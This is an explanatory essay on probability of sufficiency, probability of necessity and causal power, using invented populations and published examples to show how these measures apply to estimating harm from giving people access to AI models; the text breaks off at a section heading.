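# Probability of sufficiency and causal power as measures of harm from added capability

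## The question of whether access would be enough to cause harm

Probability of sufficiency (PS) is a measure from the theory of causation. For a capability, it is the chance that someone who lacked the capability and did no harm would have done harm with it. Probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that someone who had the capability and did harm would not have done that harm without it. Causal power, a related measure from psychology, is the probability that a cause produces its effect when no other cause does.

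The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns people who lack the capability and have done no harm. *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper dating from 2000 (Tian and Pearl, 2013), mentions a policy maker who wants to know how dangerous an exposure would be to healthy people who have not yet been exposed. A company or government deciding whom to let use an AI model is in much the same position. It needs to know how many of the people who lack the capability, and would do no harm without it, would do harm if they got it. Answering this requires comparing the same person with and without access, and nobody can observe both.

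### Access, baseline and uplift

Access (x) means that a person has the capability, such as use of a given AI model, and x' means that they do not. The outcome (y) is the harm of concern, and y' is its absence. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to do real harm, so the outcome in a study is usually a task that stands in for it. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which 157 participants worked on cybersecurity challenges in place of real attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. The concern was attackers of modest skill.

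Uplift is the change that access causes in what people can accomplish, compared with a stated baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects contradictory definitions of the term. A RAND paper counts any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK institute's definition concerns bad actors attempting harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for changes between model versions rather than changes in what people can do. The guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main label because it presupposes improvement, when access can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. This matters because much of the theory depends on whether access ever makes the outcome less likely for anyone.

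"Baseline" also has two meanings. Some people use it for a measurement of the same participants before they get the AI system, others for a separate group that never gets it. Only the separate group, formed by random assignment, supports a claim about what access caused. Researchers must also decide what that group may use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, describes basic internet access without AI as the usual choice and acknowledges that a realistic baseline is hard to simulate. Participants in the comparison group may also use a commercial chatbot at home, particularly if there is a bonus for doing well. If the chatbot helps them, the measured uplift will be too small.

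*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and calls uplift "not well defined". One can define it for a particular actor. For a low-skilled person working alone with few resources, it might mean the ability to finish a laboratory task with poor equipment and materials. The paper favors many measurements along the way over a single verdict on whether uplift occurred. PS, as Tian and Pearl define it, needs a yes-or-no outcome (they regard the extension to several values as straightforward), so anyone who applies it to a long task has to choose the point at which the task counts as done, and the result will depend on that choice.

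### Potential outcomes and the four response types

The potential-outcomes model is the standard way to reason about the unobserved side of the comparison. *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* (Greenland and Robins, 2009) recounts that Jerzy Neyman formalised the model in 1923 and Donald Rubin later named it. Each person has two potential outcomes from the start, $y_x$ with access and $y_{x'}$ without it. Whether the person gets access determines only which of the two anyone can observe.

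If the outcome is yes or no, there are four combinations of outcomes with and without access, and so four types of people. The two invented populations below have 1,000 people each, and the outcome is whether a person completes some harmful task.

| Response type | Outcome with access | Outcome without access | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabled | yes | no | 200 | 300 |
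| Prevented | no | yes | 0 | 100 |
| Outcome either way | yes | yes | 100 | 0 |
| Outcome neither way | no | no | 700 | 600 |

The prevented type could occur if a person with a workable plan asks an AI model about it, gets a confident wrong answer and drops the plan.

Suppose everyone in Population A has access. Then 300 people complete the task: the 200 enabled by access and the 100 who would do it either way. In Population B, 300 people also complete it with access, but all of them are enabled by it. Without access, 100 people in each population complete the task. Any trial would therefore find the same completion rates in both populations, 30% with access and 10% without. But the policy maker was asking how many of the 900 people who would not complete the task on their own would do so with access, and that number is 200 in A and 300 in B.

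Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, give a starker case with no average effect. In their family of 20 Greek gods and relatives, ten would die if everyone had a heart transplant, and ten would die if no one did. The transplant would still affect twelve of the 20, killing six and saving six. Hernán and Robins call the types "hurt", "helped", "doomed" and "immune", in the order of the table. Peña (2023), in *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies*, takes survival rather than death as the outcome, so there the enabled type is called "causal" and "immune" refers to people who have the outcome either way. Readers comparing the two texts need to check which event counts as y.

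The model requires that one person's access not change another person's outcome, which fails if someone with an AI model passes the answers on to a friend. It also requires a single version of access, but companies update their AI models constantly. Finally, the four types treat each person's response as fixed, when the same person might more realistically have a 10% chance of completing the task without access and a 90% chance with it. Averages such as the 30% and 10% above would still be valid in that case, but people could no longer be sorted into the four types, at least not in this simple form.

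### Comparing those with access to those without

The risk difference is the outcome rate with access minus the rate without it, here 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second, here 3. They measure the same effect on different scales, and the choice of scale matters a lot when harm is rare. Hernán and Robins describe a treatment under which three people in a million develop an outcome, against one in a million without it. The ratio is again 3, but the difference is 0.000002, or two extra cases per million people. Someone who hears only that access "triples the risk" cannot tell this case from Population A.

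In both invented populations, the risk difference is the number of people enabled minus the number prevented (200 − 0 in A, 300 − 100 in B), divided by the total population. Because it is a net figure, it can be zero or negative even when many people are enabled.

All of this assumes that the two rates are right, which requires exogeneity, meaning that people with access and people without it do not differ in how they would respond. If an experimenter randomly assigns access to half of Population A, about 150 of the 500 people with access and about 50 of the 500 without it will complete the task, so the experiment recovers the true rates of 30% and 10%.

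Now suppose that 500 people in Population A find access for themselves, and that those with harmful aims are more likely to do so. The 500 include 80 of the 100 who would complete the task either way, 140 of the 200 whom access enables, and 280 of the remaining 700. Of the 500 with access, 220 (44%) complete the task, compared with 20 (4%) of the 500 without. The apparent risk difference doubles to 0.40 and the apparent ratio rises from 3 to 11, although nobody's potential outcomes have changed.

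This failure of exogeneity is confounding. Greenland and Robins locate it in the baseline, the rates the two groups would have had if neither had access. Here 80 of the 500 seekers, or 16%, would have completed the task without help, against 4% of the others, so 12 of the 40 percentage points are confounding. The other 28 are the effect of access on the people who sought it. In this example they were easier to enable than the general population, so 28 points would be the wrong estimate for everyone else, even with the confounding removed.

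Randomisation is the usual remedy, but the same two authors caution that it guarantees only a fair procedure. The two groups can still differ by chance, in skill or in age, and in a small trial they may differ quite a bit.

Monotonicity is the assumption that access never prevents the outcome, so no one belongs to the prevented type. Tian and Pearl note that epidemiologists often call this "no prevention". The assumption holds in Population A and fails in Population B. It can fail because people follow bad advice from an AI model or waste time on it, although one can argue that they should never do worse with a model because they are free to ignore it. A trial like the one above cannot show whether monotonicity holds, because A and B give identical results.

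### Estimating a number and bounding it

An experimenter can estimate the risk difference, and the estimate approaches a single value as the number of participants grows. But even a trial of unlimited size on either population would yield only the two rates, 30% and 10%, which limit the number of enabled people to a range. At most 100 people per 1,000 can be of the prevented type, because only 100 have the outcome without access. Each additional prevented person requires one additional enabled person to keep the difference at 200. The number of enabled people is therefore between 200 and 300 per 1,000.

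An interval of this kind is a bound, and it is sharp if it is the narrowest that the data and the stated assumptions allow. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) gives the example of a website where half of users click when shown the old version of a page and half click when shown the new one. These data are consistent with the change affecting nobody, with it winning over half of the users and putting off the other half, and with anything in between. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) works through a case where the average effect is not zero. The treatment raises the success rate by 28 percentage points, so the share of people who benefit can be anything from 28% to 49%, and the share harmed anything from zero to 21%.

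A bound is easy to confuse with a confidence interval, which expresses the error from studying a sample and shrinks as the sample grows. Published bounds often need confidence intervals as well, because researchers estimate the endpoints of the bounds from a sample.

More information about the participants, such as their skill before the trial, can narrow a bound, and Kallus uses such information to tighten the interval group by group. Assuming monotonicity also narrows it. The interval from 200 to 300 shrinks to exactly 200, which is correct for Population A but misses a third of the enabled people in Population B. Any single figure for the number of people that access would enable, if calculated from the two rates alone, depends on monotonicity, even when that assumption is unstated.

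### What "by itself" can mean

No capability is sufficient for harm in the sense of being enough by itself, because somebody must also want to cause harm and have the materials and the opportunity.

Hernán and Robins address the same problem in medicine. Only some transplant patients die, so a transplant alone cannot be enough to cause death. In a deliberately oversimplified example, they suppose that it kills only patients who are allergic to anaesthesia, so the sufficient cause is the transplant plus the allergy. If 10% of one population and 1% of another have the allergy, the same operation would cause death ten times as often in the first population.

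When the cause is access to an AI model, the background factors include the person's aims, skills, money and equipment. Suppose everyone in Population A has some material that the task requires, and in an otherwise identical population only one person in ten has it, regardless of type. The number of people enabled by access is then 20 instead of 200, and the number who would complete the task with or without access is 10 instead of 100. Everyone else would not complete it either way. The AI model is the same and the risk ratio is still 3, but access would be enough for only 20 of the 990 people who would not complete the task without it, about 2%, compared with 200 of 900, or 22%, in Population A.

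The circumstances also include the baseline. Suppose that 60 of the 100 people in Population A who would complete the task with or without the AI model could do so only because they had internet search. If the baseline includes search, access to the model makes no difference to them. If the baseline includes neither search nor AI, and access means getting both, those 60 people also count as enabled, which raises the total from 200 to 260.

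## Probability of sufficiency and how it differs from necessity

The figure of 22% for Population A is a probability of sufficiency, worked out as if nobody had access yet. Usually some people have access already, and the definition has to allow for that. Pearl (1999), in *Probabilities of Causation*, gave one that does, along with two companion measures. (Tian and Pearl reused the main title for their own paper a year later.)

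$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$$

$$PS = P(y_x \mid x', y')$$

$$PNS = P(y_x, y'_{x'})$$

Here $y_x$ means that the outcome would occur with access, and $y'_{x'}$ means that it would not occur without access. The symbols after the bar describe what actually happened to the person.

PN is therefore defined only over people with both access and the outcome, and PS only over people with neither. Pearl chose the condition for PS because he wanted it to measure the capacity of x to produce y, and x can only produce y where y is absent. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) has no such condition, so it is the share of the whole population that belongs to the enabled type.

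The version of Population A in which 500 people find access for themselves shows what each condition does:

| What happened | Enabled | Outcome either way | Outcome neither way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access, outcome | 140 | 80 | 0 | 220 |
| Access, no outcome | 0 | 0 | 280 | 280 |
| No access, outcome | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| No access, no outcome | 60 | 0 | 420 | 480 |

PN is 140 out of 220, or 64%. PS is 60 out of 480, or 12.5%, and PNS is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. If an experimenter had handed out access at random, PS would be 22%. PS is lower here because most of the people who were easiest to enable already have access and no longer count towards it. So PS can change as access spreads, even if the AI model and everyone's potential outcomes stay the same.

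Pearl also defines two variants that condition only on the outcome. The probability of enablement, $P(y_x \mid y')$, covers everyone without the outcome, including those who already have access. In the table it is 60 out of 760, or 8%. The probability of disablement, $P(y'_{x'} \mid y)$, covers everyone with the outcome, and in the table it is 140 out of 240, or 58%. Pearl recommends it for judging prevention programmes.

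### The identity linking the three measures

The 200 enabled people appear in only two rows of the table. This is true of any population. An enabled person who has access must show the outcome, and an enabled person without access must not, so nobody of this type can be in the other two rows. In symbols, splitting the enabled people by whether they have access gives

$$y_x \wedge y'_{x'} = (x \wedge y \wedge y'_{x'}) \vee (x' \wedge y' \wedge y_x)$$

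where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The two halves cannot both be true of one person, so their probabilities add up:

$$PNS = P(x,y)\,PN + P(x',y')\,PS$$

For the table this is 0.22 × 0.636 + 0.48 × 0.125 = 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20.

The proof requires only what Pearl calls consistency, which means that a person who has access shows the outcome they would show if someone had given them access. It does not require exogeneity or monotonicity. But the identity is not enough to calculate PN or PS, because the data contain only the row totals.

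Random assignment simplifies the relation, because the enabled people then make up the same share of those with access as of those without. PN becomes PNS divided by the outcome rate with access, and PS becomes PNS divided by one minus the outcome rate without access. In Population A, PN is 0.20/0.30 = 67% and PS is 0.20/0.90 = 22%. Population B has the same trial results, but its PN is 100% and its PS is 33%.

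### Necessary but hardly sufficient, and the reverse

Suppose someone fires at a person 1,000 metres away and kills them. Shots from that distance rarely hit, so the probability of sufficiency is close to zero. On a typical occasion when nobody fired and nobody died, a shot would probably not have killed anyone. The probability of necessity is close to one, because this victim would be alive if the shooter had not fired. Pearl (1999) uses the case to argue that a general tendency is a poor guide to blame. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues retell it with a gunman in a seemingly deserted public place in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (2015), and expect that a court would convict him however unlikely the hit was.

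Oxygen is as necessary for a house fire as a lit match, but few people would accept it as the explanation. Pearl (2019) explains why in *Sufficient Causes*. If a fire starts whenever oxygen and a lit match are both present, and the two are independent, then the probability of sufficiency (PS) for the match is the probability that oxygen is present, which is nearly one. PS for oxygen is the probability that someone strikes a match, which is tiny. A factor's PS therefore depends on how common the other conditions it needs are. If access to an AI model leads to harm only when combined with a harmful aim, PS for access will be low because such aims are rare, and PS for the aim will rise as access spreads.

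In an appendix to the same paper, coin tosses decide whether there is oxygen and whether someone strikes a match. If a single coin decides both, oxygen is missing whenever nobody strikes a match, so PS for the match is zero, although an experimenter who struck matches regardless of the coin would start a fire half the time. For two independent coins, Pearl gives a PS of 1/3, which looks like a slip. That is the probability of enablement, the chance of oxygen given only that there is no fire. His definition of PS also requires that nobody struck a match, which makes the chance 1/2, the same as in the experiment.

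In the reverse case, a cause is sufficient but unnecessary. An example is a firing squad of two perfect marksmen who shoot if a court orders the execution, which it does with probability one half. If both shoot, neither shot was necessary, because the other would have killed the prisoner anyway, so PN is zero. If neither shoots, a shot from either would have killed him, so PS is one. The identity gives PNS = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½.

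Pearl proves two general results that explain why PN and PS differ. Adding an obstacle that blocks the outcome at random leaves PN unchanged, and adding an independent alternative cause leaves PS unchanged. Population A can illustrate both results, again with invented numbers and random assignment.

The scarce material in the earlier example is such an obstacle. It cuts PS from 22% to 2% but leaves PN at 67%, because anyone who completed the task must have had the material. Suppose instead that everyone has the material and that half of the population, regardless of type, can get an expert to do the task for them. PN drops to 15% (100 of the 650 who would complete the task with access), while PS stays at 22% (100 of the 450 who would fail without access).

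This second result complicates the use of PS as a measure of danger. The number of people whom access enables has halved, from 200 to 100, but the group over which PS is calculated has also halved, so PS is unchanged. PS alone would not show that the expert had made access matter less.

### Radiation and leukaemia

Pearl uses nuclear tests in Nevada, whose fallout reached children in southern Utah, as an example of a real harm that nobody could study by random assignment. He compares leukaemia deaths among children with high and low exposure, using data from a 1990 book by Finkelstein and Levin.

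| | High exposure | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Died of leukaemia | 30 | 16 |
| Survived | 69,130 | 59,010 |

Pearl converted the book's rates per person-year to numbers of children by assuming ten years of observation, so the numbers are not actual counts.

The death rate is 30/69,160, or 4.34 per 10,000, with high exposure and 16/59,026, or 2.71 per 10,000, with low exposure. If exposure was exogenous and never saved a child's life, PNS is the difference, 1.63 per 10,000. Dividing by the rate with high exposure gives a PN of 37.5%. Dividing by one minus the rate with low exposure gives a PS of 0.000163, or about one in 6,100. (Pearl prints 0.37535 and 0.0001625, where the counts give 0.3751 and 0.0001628.)

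A child who died after high exposure had a 37.5% chance of having died because of it (PN), while a surviving child with low exposure would have had about one chance in 6,100 of dying if the exposure had been high (PS = 0.000163). PN is about 2,300 times as large as PS, but the two describe similar amounts of harm, since 37.5% of the 30 deaths is about 11 children and 0.000163 of the 59,010 survivors is about 10. PS is much smaller because it is a share of the many survivors rather than of the few deaths. It will be minute for any rare outcome, because nearly everyone is in its denominator.

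Both assumptions are open to question. Pearl mentions that terrain and altitude might affect a child's exposure to both fallout and cosmic radiation, in which case the comparison needs adjusting. He also cites Robins and Greenland's objection that radiation is used to treat cancer, so exposure might conceivably have helped someone. A more basic problem is that there were only 46 deaths. A rough 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio, calculated here from the counts, runs from 0.9 to 2.9, so chance alone could explain the difference. The example shows how the measures behave, but it is weak evidence about fallout.

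### From a small probability to a number of cases

PS is a probability per person. The number of new cases to expect from giving more people access is

$$\text{new cases} = PS \times \text{people newly given access who would otherwise do no harm}$$

If PS is one in a million and 100 million such people get access, the expected number of cases is 100. At the PS from the leukaemia data, it would be about 16,000. A low PS can therefore still mean substantial harm, and judging whether a PS is acceptable requires knowing how many people will get access and how bad each case would be.

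When harm is rare, "people who would otherwise do no harm" is nearly everyone, so the distinction hardly matters. It does matter when the outcome is common. In the table above, 20 of the remaining 500 people complete the task anyway, so extending access to all 500 creates 480 × 12.5% = 60 new cases. The formula counts only harms that access creates, so finding the net change requires subtracting any cases that access prevents. It also assumes that the people about to get access resemble the people whom PS describes.

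PS also depends on how the event is defined. Hannart and colleagues show this with the European heatwave of 2003. For illustration, they assume that a summer that hot comes once in 125 years with human greenhouse gas emissions and once in 1,250 years without them, values within the range that climate simulations support. For the summer of 2003 alone, PN is 0.9 and PS is 0.0072, so the emissions were very likely a necessary cause and almost certainly not a sufficient one. But if the event is at least one such summer in 200 years, both measures are about 0.8. That calculation assumes a constant climate over the 200 years, which they concede is unrealistic. Allowing for gradual warming would lower PS, perhaps by a lot.

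Whether access is "sufficient for harm" can depend on whether that means harm by a particular person or harm by anyone. Suppose a million people who would otherwise do no harm get access, and each independently has a one in a million chance of being enabled to do harm. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is then only one in a million for any particular person, but the chance that at least one person does harm is 63%. With 100 million people, it is practically certain that at least one will.

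### What courts ask and what a decision on access asks

A court deals with harm that has already happened. It is established that the defendant acted (x) and the victim suffered (y), so the court has to decide whether the harm would have happened anyway. PN is the probability that it would not have. According to Hannart and colleagues, a civil claim succeeds if PN exceeds one half, while a criminal conviction requires a value close to one.

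The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) concerned a 20-year minimum sentence for supplying a drug when death "results from" its use. Joshua Banka had died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Two experts called the heroin a contributing factor, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. The court ruled that, at least where the drug would not have killed on its own, prosecutors must show that the victim would have survived without it, not just that it contributed to the death.

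The opinion compares this to a baseball game that ends 1–0. The victory results from the only home run, even though good pitching and the decision to schedule the game were also necessary. In a game that ends 5–2, an early home run makes no difference to who wins. The test does not depend on how often home runs win games, so PS plays no part in it. But the firing squad is a problem for the test, because each marksman could truthfully say that the prisoner would have died anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a victim whom one attacker stabs and another shoots at the same moment. It acknowledged that courts generally convict in such cases, but left the question open.

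Civil courts have often used a risk ratio above 2 as the threshold for liability. Tian and Pearl explain that, without confounding, the probability of necessity (PN) is at least one minus the reciprocal of the risk ratio, so a ratio above 2 puts PN above one half. The ratio in the leukaemia data is 1.6. On those figures and Pearl's assumptions, exposure caused about 11 of the 30 deaths, but no single family could show that it more probably than not caused their child's death.

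PN and PS also leave out how a cause worked. Pearl describes a lamp that lights if either of two switches is on, where turning on the first also disconnects the second. With both on, only the first switch keeps the lamp lit, but the two have identical PN and PS because these measures depend only on inputs and outputs. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*. In their example, a bank rejects a woman with bad credit without looking at her credit score, yet PN and PS assign her credit a share of responsibility comparable to that of her sex. They instead ask what would change if the steps that never ran stayed switched off. Their "sufficiency" question differs from Pearl's PS because it asks whether the outcome would persist with nothing changed. How a cause worked matters for assigning blame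 after an incident, when an investigator may want to know which of several tools an attacker relied on, but it matters less for predicting how many incidents there will be.

Someone deciding on future access has no harm to explain yet. Hannart and colleagues compare the judge, who looks back, with the planner, who looks ahead, and they find that the planner needs both measures. The cost of leaving emissions unlimited depends on PS, and the benefit of limiting them depends on PN. For access to an AI model, the two terms of the identity correspond to two different decisions. In the table, extending access to the 500 people who lack it would add 60 cases, which is the PS term. Withdrawing it from the 500 who have it would remove 140, which is the PN term, provided that they do not keep what they learned. A company that has not released a model faces only the first decision. (Statisticians disagree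 about whether such decisions should rest on individual-level measures at all.)

### When the measure is undefined

PN is conditional on a person having access to the model and causing harm. Nobody has access before the model's release, so this condition is never met and PN is undefined. At that point, PS is the share of enabled people among everyone who would do no harm without the model, which is 22% for Population A.

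If everyone in Population A has access, 300 people complete the task, PN is 200 out of 300, and PS is undefined because nobody lacks access. PNS is still 20%, since the PS term in the identity has a weight of zero. PS is also undefined if everyone without access produces the outcome anyway, as might happen with a study task that is too easy.

A more likely difficulty is that the group exists but is very small. If 99% of people use some AI model, the remaining 1% may be unusual in age, income or interests, and PS describes only them. An analyst can avoid this by redefining x as access to a stronger model and x' as having only the models already available. That changes the baseline and therefore the question, and the new question is probably the one a company faces when it has a model on the market and is about to release the next.

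## Causal power and its formula

If nearly everyone can complete a study task without access, the risk difference will be small, however much access would help the few who can't. A reader may then conclude that the capability is weak. *Causal Mechanism and Probability* (Glymour and Cheng, 1998) describes an imaginary population where smokers and non-smokers are alike in every other way. Asbestos levels are so high that 90% of non-smokers get lung cancer, compared with 95% of smokers. The difference is only 5 percentage points, and many smokers might think the risk worth taking. But only 10 in 100 people would escape cancer without smoking, and smoking would give it to half of them. The causal power of smoking is therefore 50%.

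### Two ways to get a difference of zero

The idea comes from *From Covariation to Causation* (Cheng, 1997), which tried to explain how people learn about causes from observable events. Many psychologists measured the strength of a cause by the risk difference, which they call ΔP or contingency. Cheng experienced the limits of this measure when a doctor tested her for food allergies by scratching her back and putting a different food on each scratch. Hives broke out at every spot, including where the doctor had scratched the skin without applying any food. The risk difference was zero for every food, yet the doctor did not conclude that Cheng had no food allergies. Scratching alone caused hives, so the test could not show whether any of the foods would cause them too.

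If hives had appeared at three in ten spots both with and without food, the difference of zero would have been good evidence that the foods were harmless. No psychological theory of the time explained why a difference of zero should indicate harmlessness in this case but be inconclusive in the other.

Conversely, the power of a cause to prevent an effect can't be estimated when the effect would be absent anyway. Cheng imagines a trial of a headache drug in which the drug and placebo groups have equally few headaches because nobody in either group had a headache to begin with. Such a trial can't show whether the drug relieves headaches.

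Cheng bases her solution on an analogy with physics. Boyle's law relates the pressure and volume of a gas, and the kinetic theory uses the motion of particles too small to see to explain the law and when it holds. Causal power has the role of the particles in Cheng's theory. It is an unobservable probability that explains both the differences people observe and when those differences are uninformative. She claims only that people follow a rough version of the algebra.

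### Deriving the formula

The derivation uses what computer scientists call a noisy-OR gate, as Glymour (1998) points out in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes*. An ordinary OR gate's output is on if at least one input is on. In the noisy version, each input that is on has only a certain probability of switching the output on.

One input here is access. Let $q$ be its causal power, the probability that it produces the outcome in someone who has it. Cheng combines all other causes, known and unknown, into a single background cause. Let $b$ be the probability that this background cause produces the outcome. Without access, only the background can do so:

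$$P(y \mid x') = b$$

With access, the outcome occurs if access produces it, the background produces it, or both do. Adding $q$ and $b$ counts the cases of "both" twice. If the two act independently, those cases have probability $qb$, so

$$P(y \mid x) = q + b - qb$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

$$P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x') = q(1 - b)$$

The risk difference is thus the causal power multiplied by the share of people in whom the background leaves room for an effect. Since $b$ is the outcome rate without access, anyone who knows the two rates can solve for $q$:

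$$q = \frac{P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')}{1 - P(y \mid x')}$$

In Population A this is 0.20/0.90, or 22%. The calculation uses how often the outcome occurs without access, so it does not require knowing what the other causes are.

If the baseline is 1, the formula becomes 0/0 and causal power is undefined, as in the allergy test. If the baseline is close to 1, causal power is defined but the estimate is imprecise. With 500 smokers and 500 non-smokers in the asbestos example, a rough 95% confidence interval for causal power would run from 21% to 69%. At a baseline of zero, causal power equals the risk difference, and the two are nearly the same for any rare outcome. In Pearl's leukaemia data, dividing by one minus the baseline changes the result by less than 0.03%. The correction therefore matters a lot for study tasks that many people can complete anyway, but hardly at all for rare harms.

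The formula also requires that the background cause be as common with access as without. If it is not, there are two background rates, $b_x$ with access and $b_{x'}$ without, and the equation becomes

$$P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x') = q(1 - b_x) + (b_x - b_{x'})$$

In Cheng's example, someone notices that mothers who breast-feed are more absent-minded than mothers who do not. Mothers who breast-feed may also get less sleep, because they get up at night. The last term could then account for the whole difference, even if $q$ is zero.

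In the version of Population A in which 500 people find access for themselves, access causes 28 points of the 40-percentage-point difference. The background rate among those people is 16%, so the 28 points equal $q$ times 0.84, which makes $q$ 33%. The simple formula would give 42% from the observed rates of 44% and 4%, and no one could detect the error from those two rates alone.

### Causes that prevent

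If access can only prevent the outcome, the outcome occurs when the background produces it and access fails to stop it. With $p$ as the preventive power, the rate with access is $b(1 - p)$, so

$$p = \frac{P(y \mid x') - P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x')}$$

Suppose that 30% of people complete a task on their own, but 24% complete it with access to an AI model that gives poor advice. The preventive power of access is then 0.06/0.30, or 20%. Preventive power is undefined when the baseline is zero, as in the headache trial.

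Cheng's theory uses the first formula when the difference is positive and the second when it is negative. Neither formula suits a cause that enables some people and prevents others. For Population B, the first formula gives 22%, but PS is 33%.

### The assumptions and what they exclude

*Assessing Interactive Causal Influence* (Novick and Cheng, 2004) lists four assumptions behind the formula, besides the absence of confounding. The table shows how they apply to access.

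| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Access and the background causes influence the outcome independently | Access that works only together with another cause, or through a step that other causes also need |
| Background causes can produce the outcome but not prevent it | Unnoticed safeguards |
| The power of a cause does not depend on how often the cause occurs | Access that works better on the people who tend to seek it |
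| The outcome never occurs without a cause | Outcomes that arise from nothing |
| Background causes are equally common with and without access | Confounding |

The assumption that every outcome has a cause is easy to satisfy, because the background includes unknown causes. The other assumptions are harder to satisfy. For example, when people in Population A found access for themselves, access had a power of 33% among those who sought it and 12.5% (60 of 480) among the rest.

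Unnoticed safeguards make the estimate too low, as Novick and Cheng acknowledge. Suppose that access has a causal power of 50% and that background causes alone would lead 20% of people to complete the task, but an unnoticed safeguard stops half of all attempts. Without access, 10% of people complete the task. With access, 60% would complete it if nothing stopped them, but only 30% do. These are the rates for Population A, so the formula again gives 22%, less than half the true power. According to Glymour, even an experiment that controls who gets access cannot recover the power in such a case.

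### Causes that work only together

A capability usually needs something else, such as skill or materials, to cause harm. Novick and Cheng extended the theory of causal power to causes of this kind, which they call conjunctive. One of their examples is flu, which often requires both the virus and low resistance.

The method starts from what two causes would do if they did not interact. Suppose one cause produces an effect in two thirds of cases, the other produces it in one third, and nothing else produces it. Both fail in 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 of cases, so the effect should occur in the other 7/9. A common measure of interaction takes the effect of one cause when the other is present and subtracts its effect when the other is absent. This gives (7/9 − 1/3) − (2/3 − 0) = −2/9, which would mean that the causes obstruct each other, although the example assumes they do not. The value is negative because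 neither cause can produce the effect in cases where the other already has.

Novick and Cheng instead compare the observed rate with the 7/9, or in general with

$$E = 1 - (1 - q_1)(1 - q_2)(1 - b)$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the powers of the two causes acting separately. If the observed rate with both causes, $R$, is higher than $E$, the power of the combination is

$$q_{12} = \frac{R - E}{1 - E}$$

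This is the original formula with $E$ as the baseline. If $R$ is lower than $E$, the combination prevents some of the cases that the separate causes would have produced, and its preventive power is $(E - R)/E$.

In a hypothetical trial with four groups, the completion rate is 20% for people with neither access nor skill, 20% with access only, 20% with skill only, and 60% with both. Neither factor raises the rate by itself, so $E$ is 20% and the power of the combination is 0.40/0.80, or 50%. The power of access depends on who is studied. It is 0% if all participants are unskilled, 50% if all are skilled, and 5% if one in ten is skilled.

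Participants who all have the skill will tend to credit access alone. Cheng explains this by distinguishing a cause from an enabling condition, which is a factor present in all the cases people are comparing. Oxygen is usually an enabling condition for fire, but if a fire broke out in a factory that normally kept oxygen out, people would reasonably blame the oxygen.

To attribute an effect to one of two possible causes, a learner needs to see cases where the causes occur separately. *How multiple causes combine* (2015) illustrates this with a few short examples. If an effect follows X and Y together but not Y alone, a learner can attribute it to X. Without the cases of Y alone, X and Y are confounded. If X alone also fails to produce the effect, X and Y do not act independently.

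Cheng and Novick (2005), in *Constraints and Nonconstraints in Causal Learning*, discuss a drug that may have a side effect only when patients swallow it. Comparing patients who take the pill with patients who take nothing would be a poor test, because the medicine, the act of swallowing and any placebo effect would all change at once. A better test varies the medicine and the swallowing separately. Similarly, if a trial gives one group an AI model and a training session and gives the other group nothing, researchers cannot tell whether the model or the training session helped.

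The 2004 theory covers only two yes-or-no factors. A task that needs access, skill and materials would require at least eight groups, and each further factor would double that number.

### The same formula for probability of sufficiency

If access is exogenous and never prevents the outcome, PS is the risk difference divided by one minus the baseline, as in the leukaemia example. Tian and Pearl point out that this equals Cheng's causal power and the "relative difference", which epidemiologists use to measure a population's susceptibility to a risk factor.

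Epidemiologists published these formulas decades earlier. In a footnote, Novick and Cheng credit Sheps with publishing both in 1958, as estimates of harmful and beneficial effects. Khoury, Flanders, Greenland and Adams rederived the formula for harmful effects in 1989, from assumptions similar to Cheng's, and proposed it as a measure of susceptibility. Pearl needed weaker assumptions than Cheng, because PS doesn't require specifying how access and the background causes combine.

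In Population A, PS concerns only the 900 people who would not complete the task without access, of whom access enables 200 (22%). Causal power rests on stronger assumptions and also applies to the 100 who would complete the task anyway. If access acts independently of the background, it produces the outcome in 22% of them too, or about 22 people, although the outcome would have occurred regardless. No experiment could identify those 22. Glymour describes the disagreement as whether causal power belongs to the properties of things or to the individuals they affect, and calls it "metaphysics, but not just metaphysics". Independence imposes a constraint that need not hold when people are simply sorted into response types.

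PS and causal power can also differ in value. Suppose a task requires a workable plan, and half of people could carry one out, wherever it came from. Half of people find a plan on their own, and access independently gives a plan to half of all people. Without access, 25% of people complete the task. With access, 75% have a plan and 37.5% complete the task. The formula correctly gives a PS of 0.125/0.75, or 17%. The causal power of access is 25%, the share of people who would complete the task with access if nobody could find a plan any other way.

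PS is lower because some of the people who fail without access already have a plan but cannot carry it out, so access does not help them. Glymour and Cheng claim that the formula still recovers causal power in chains like this one. But their proof seems mistaken, because it treats the routes to the outcome as independent even when they share a final step. Real tasks often have a shared final step, because many ways of getting a plan lead to the same practical difficulties.

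Psychologists who accept causal power expect it to stay the same across populations. Novick and Cheng treat it as a property of the relation between cause and effect that does not depend on how often other causes produce the effect. Glymour and Cheng therefore apply the 50% from the asbestos population to one where other causes give cancer to 20% of people. Smoking should cause cancer in half of the remaining 80%, raising the rate to 60%. PS is not assumed to carry over in this way, since it describes a particular group of people and can change as access spreads.

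### The objection that powers must be 0 or 1

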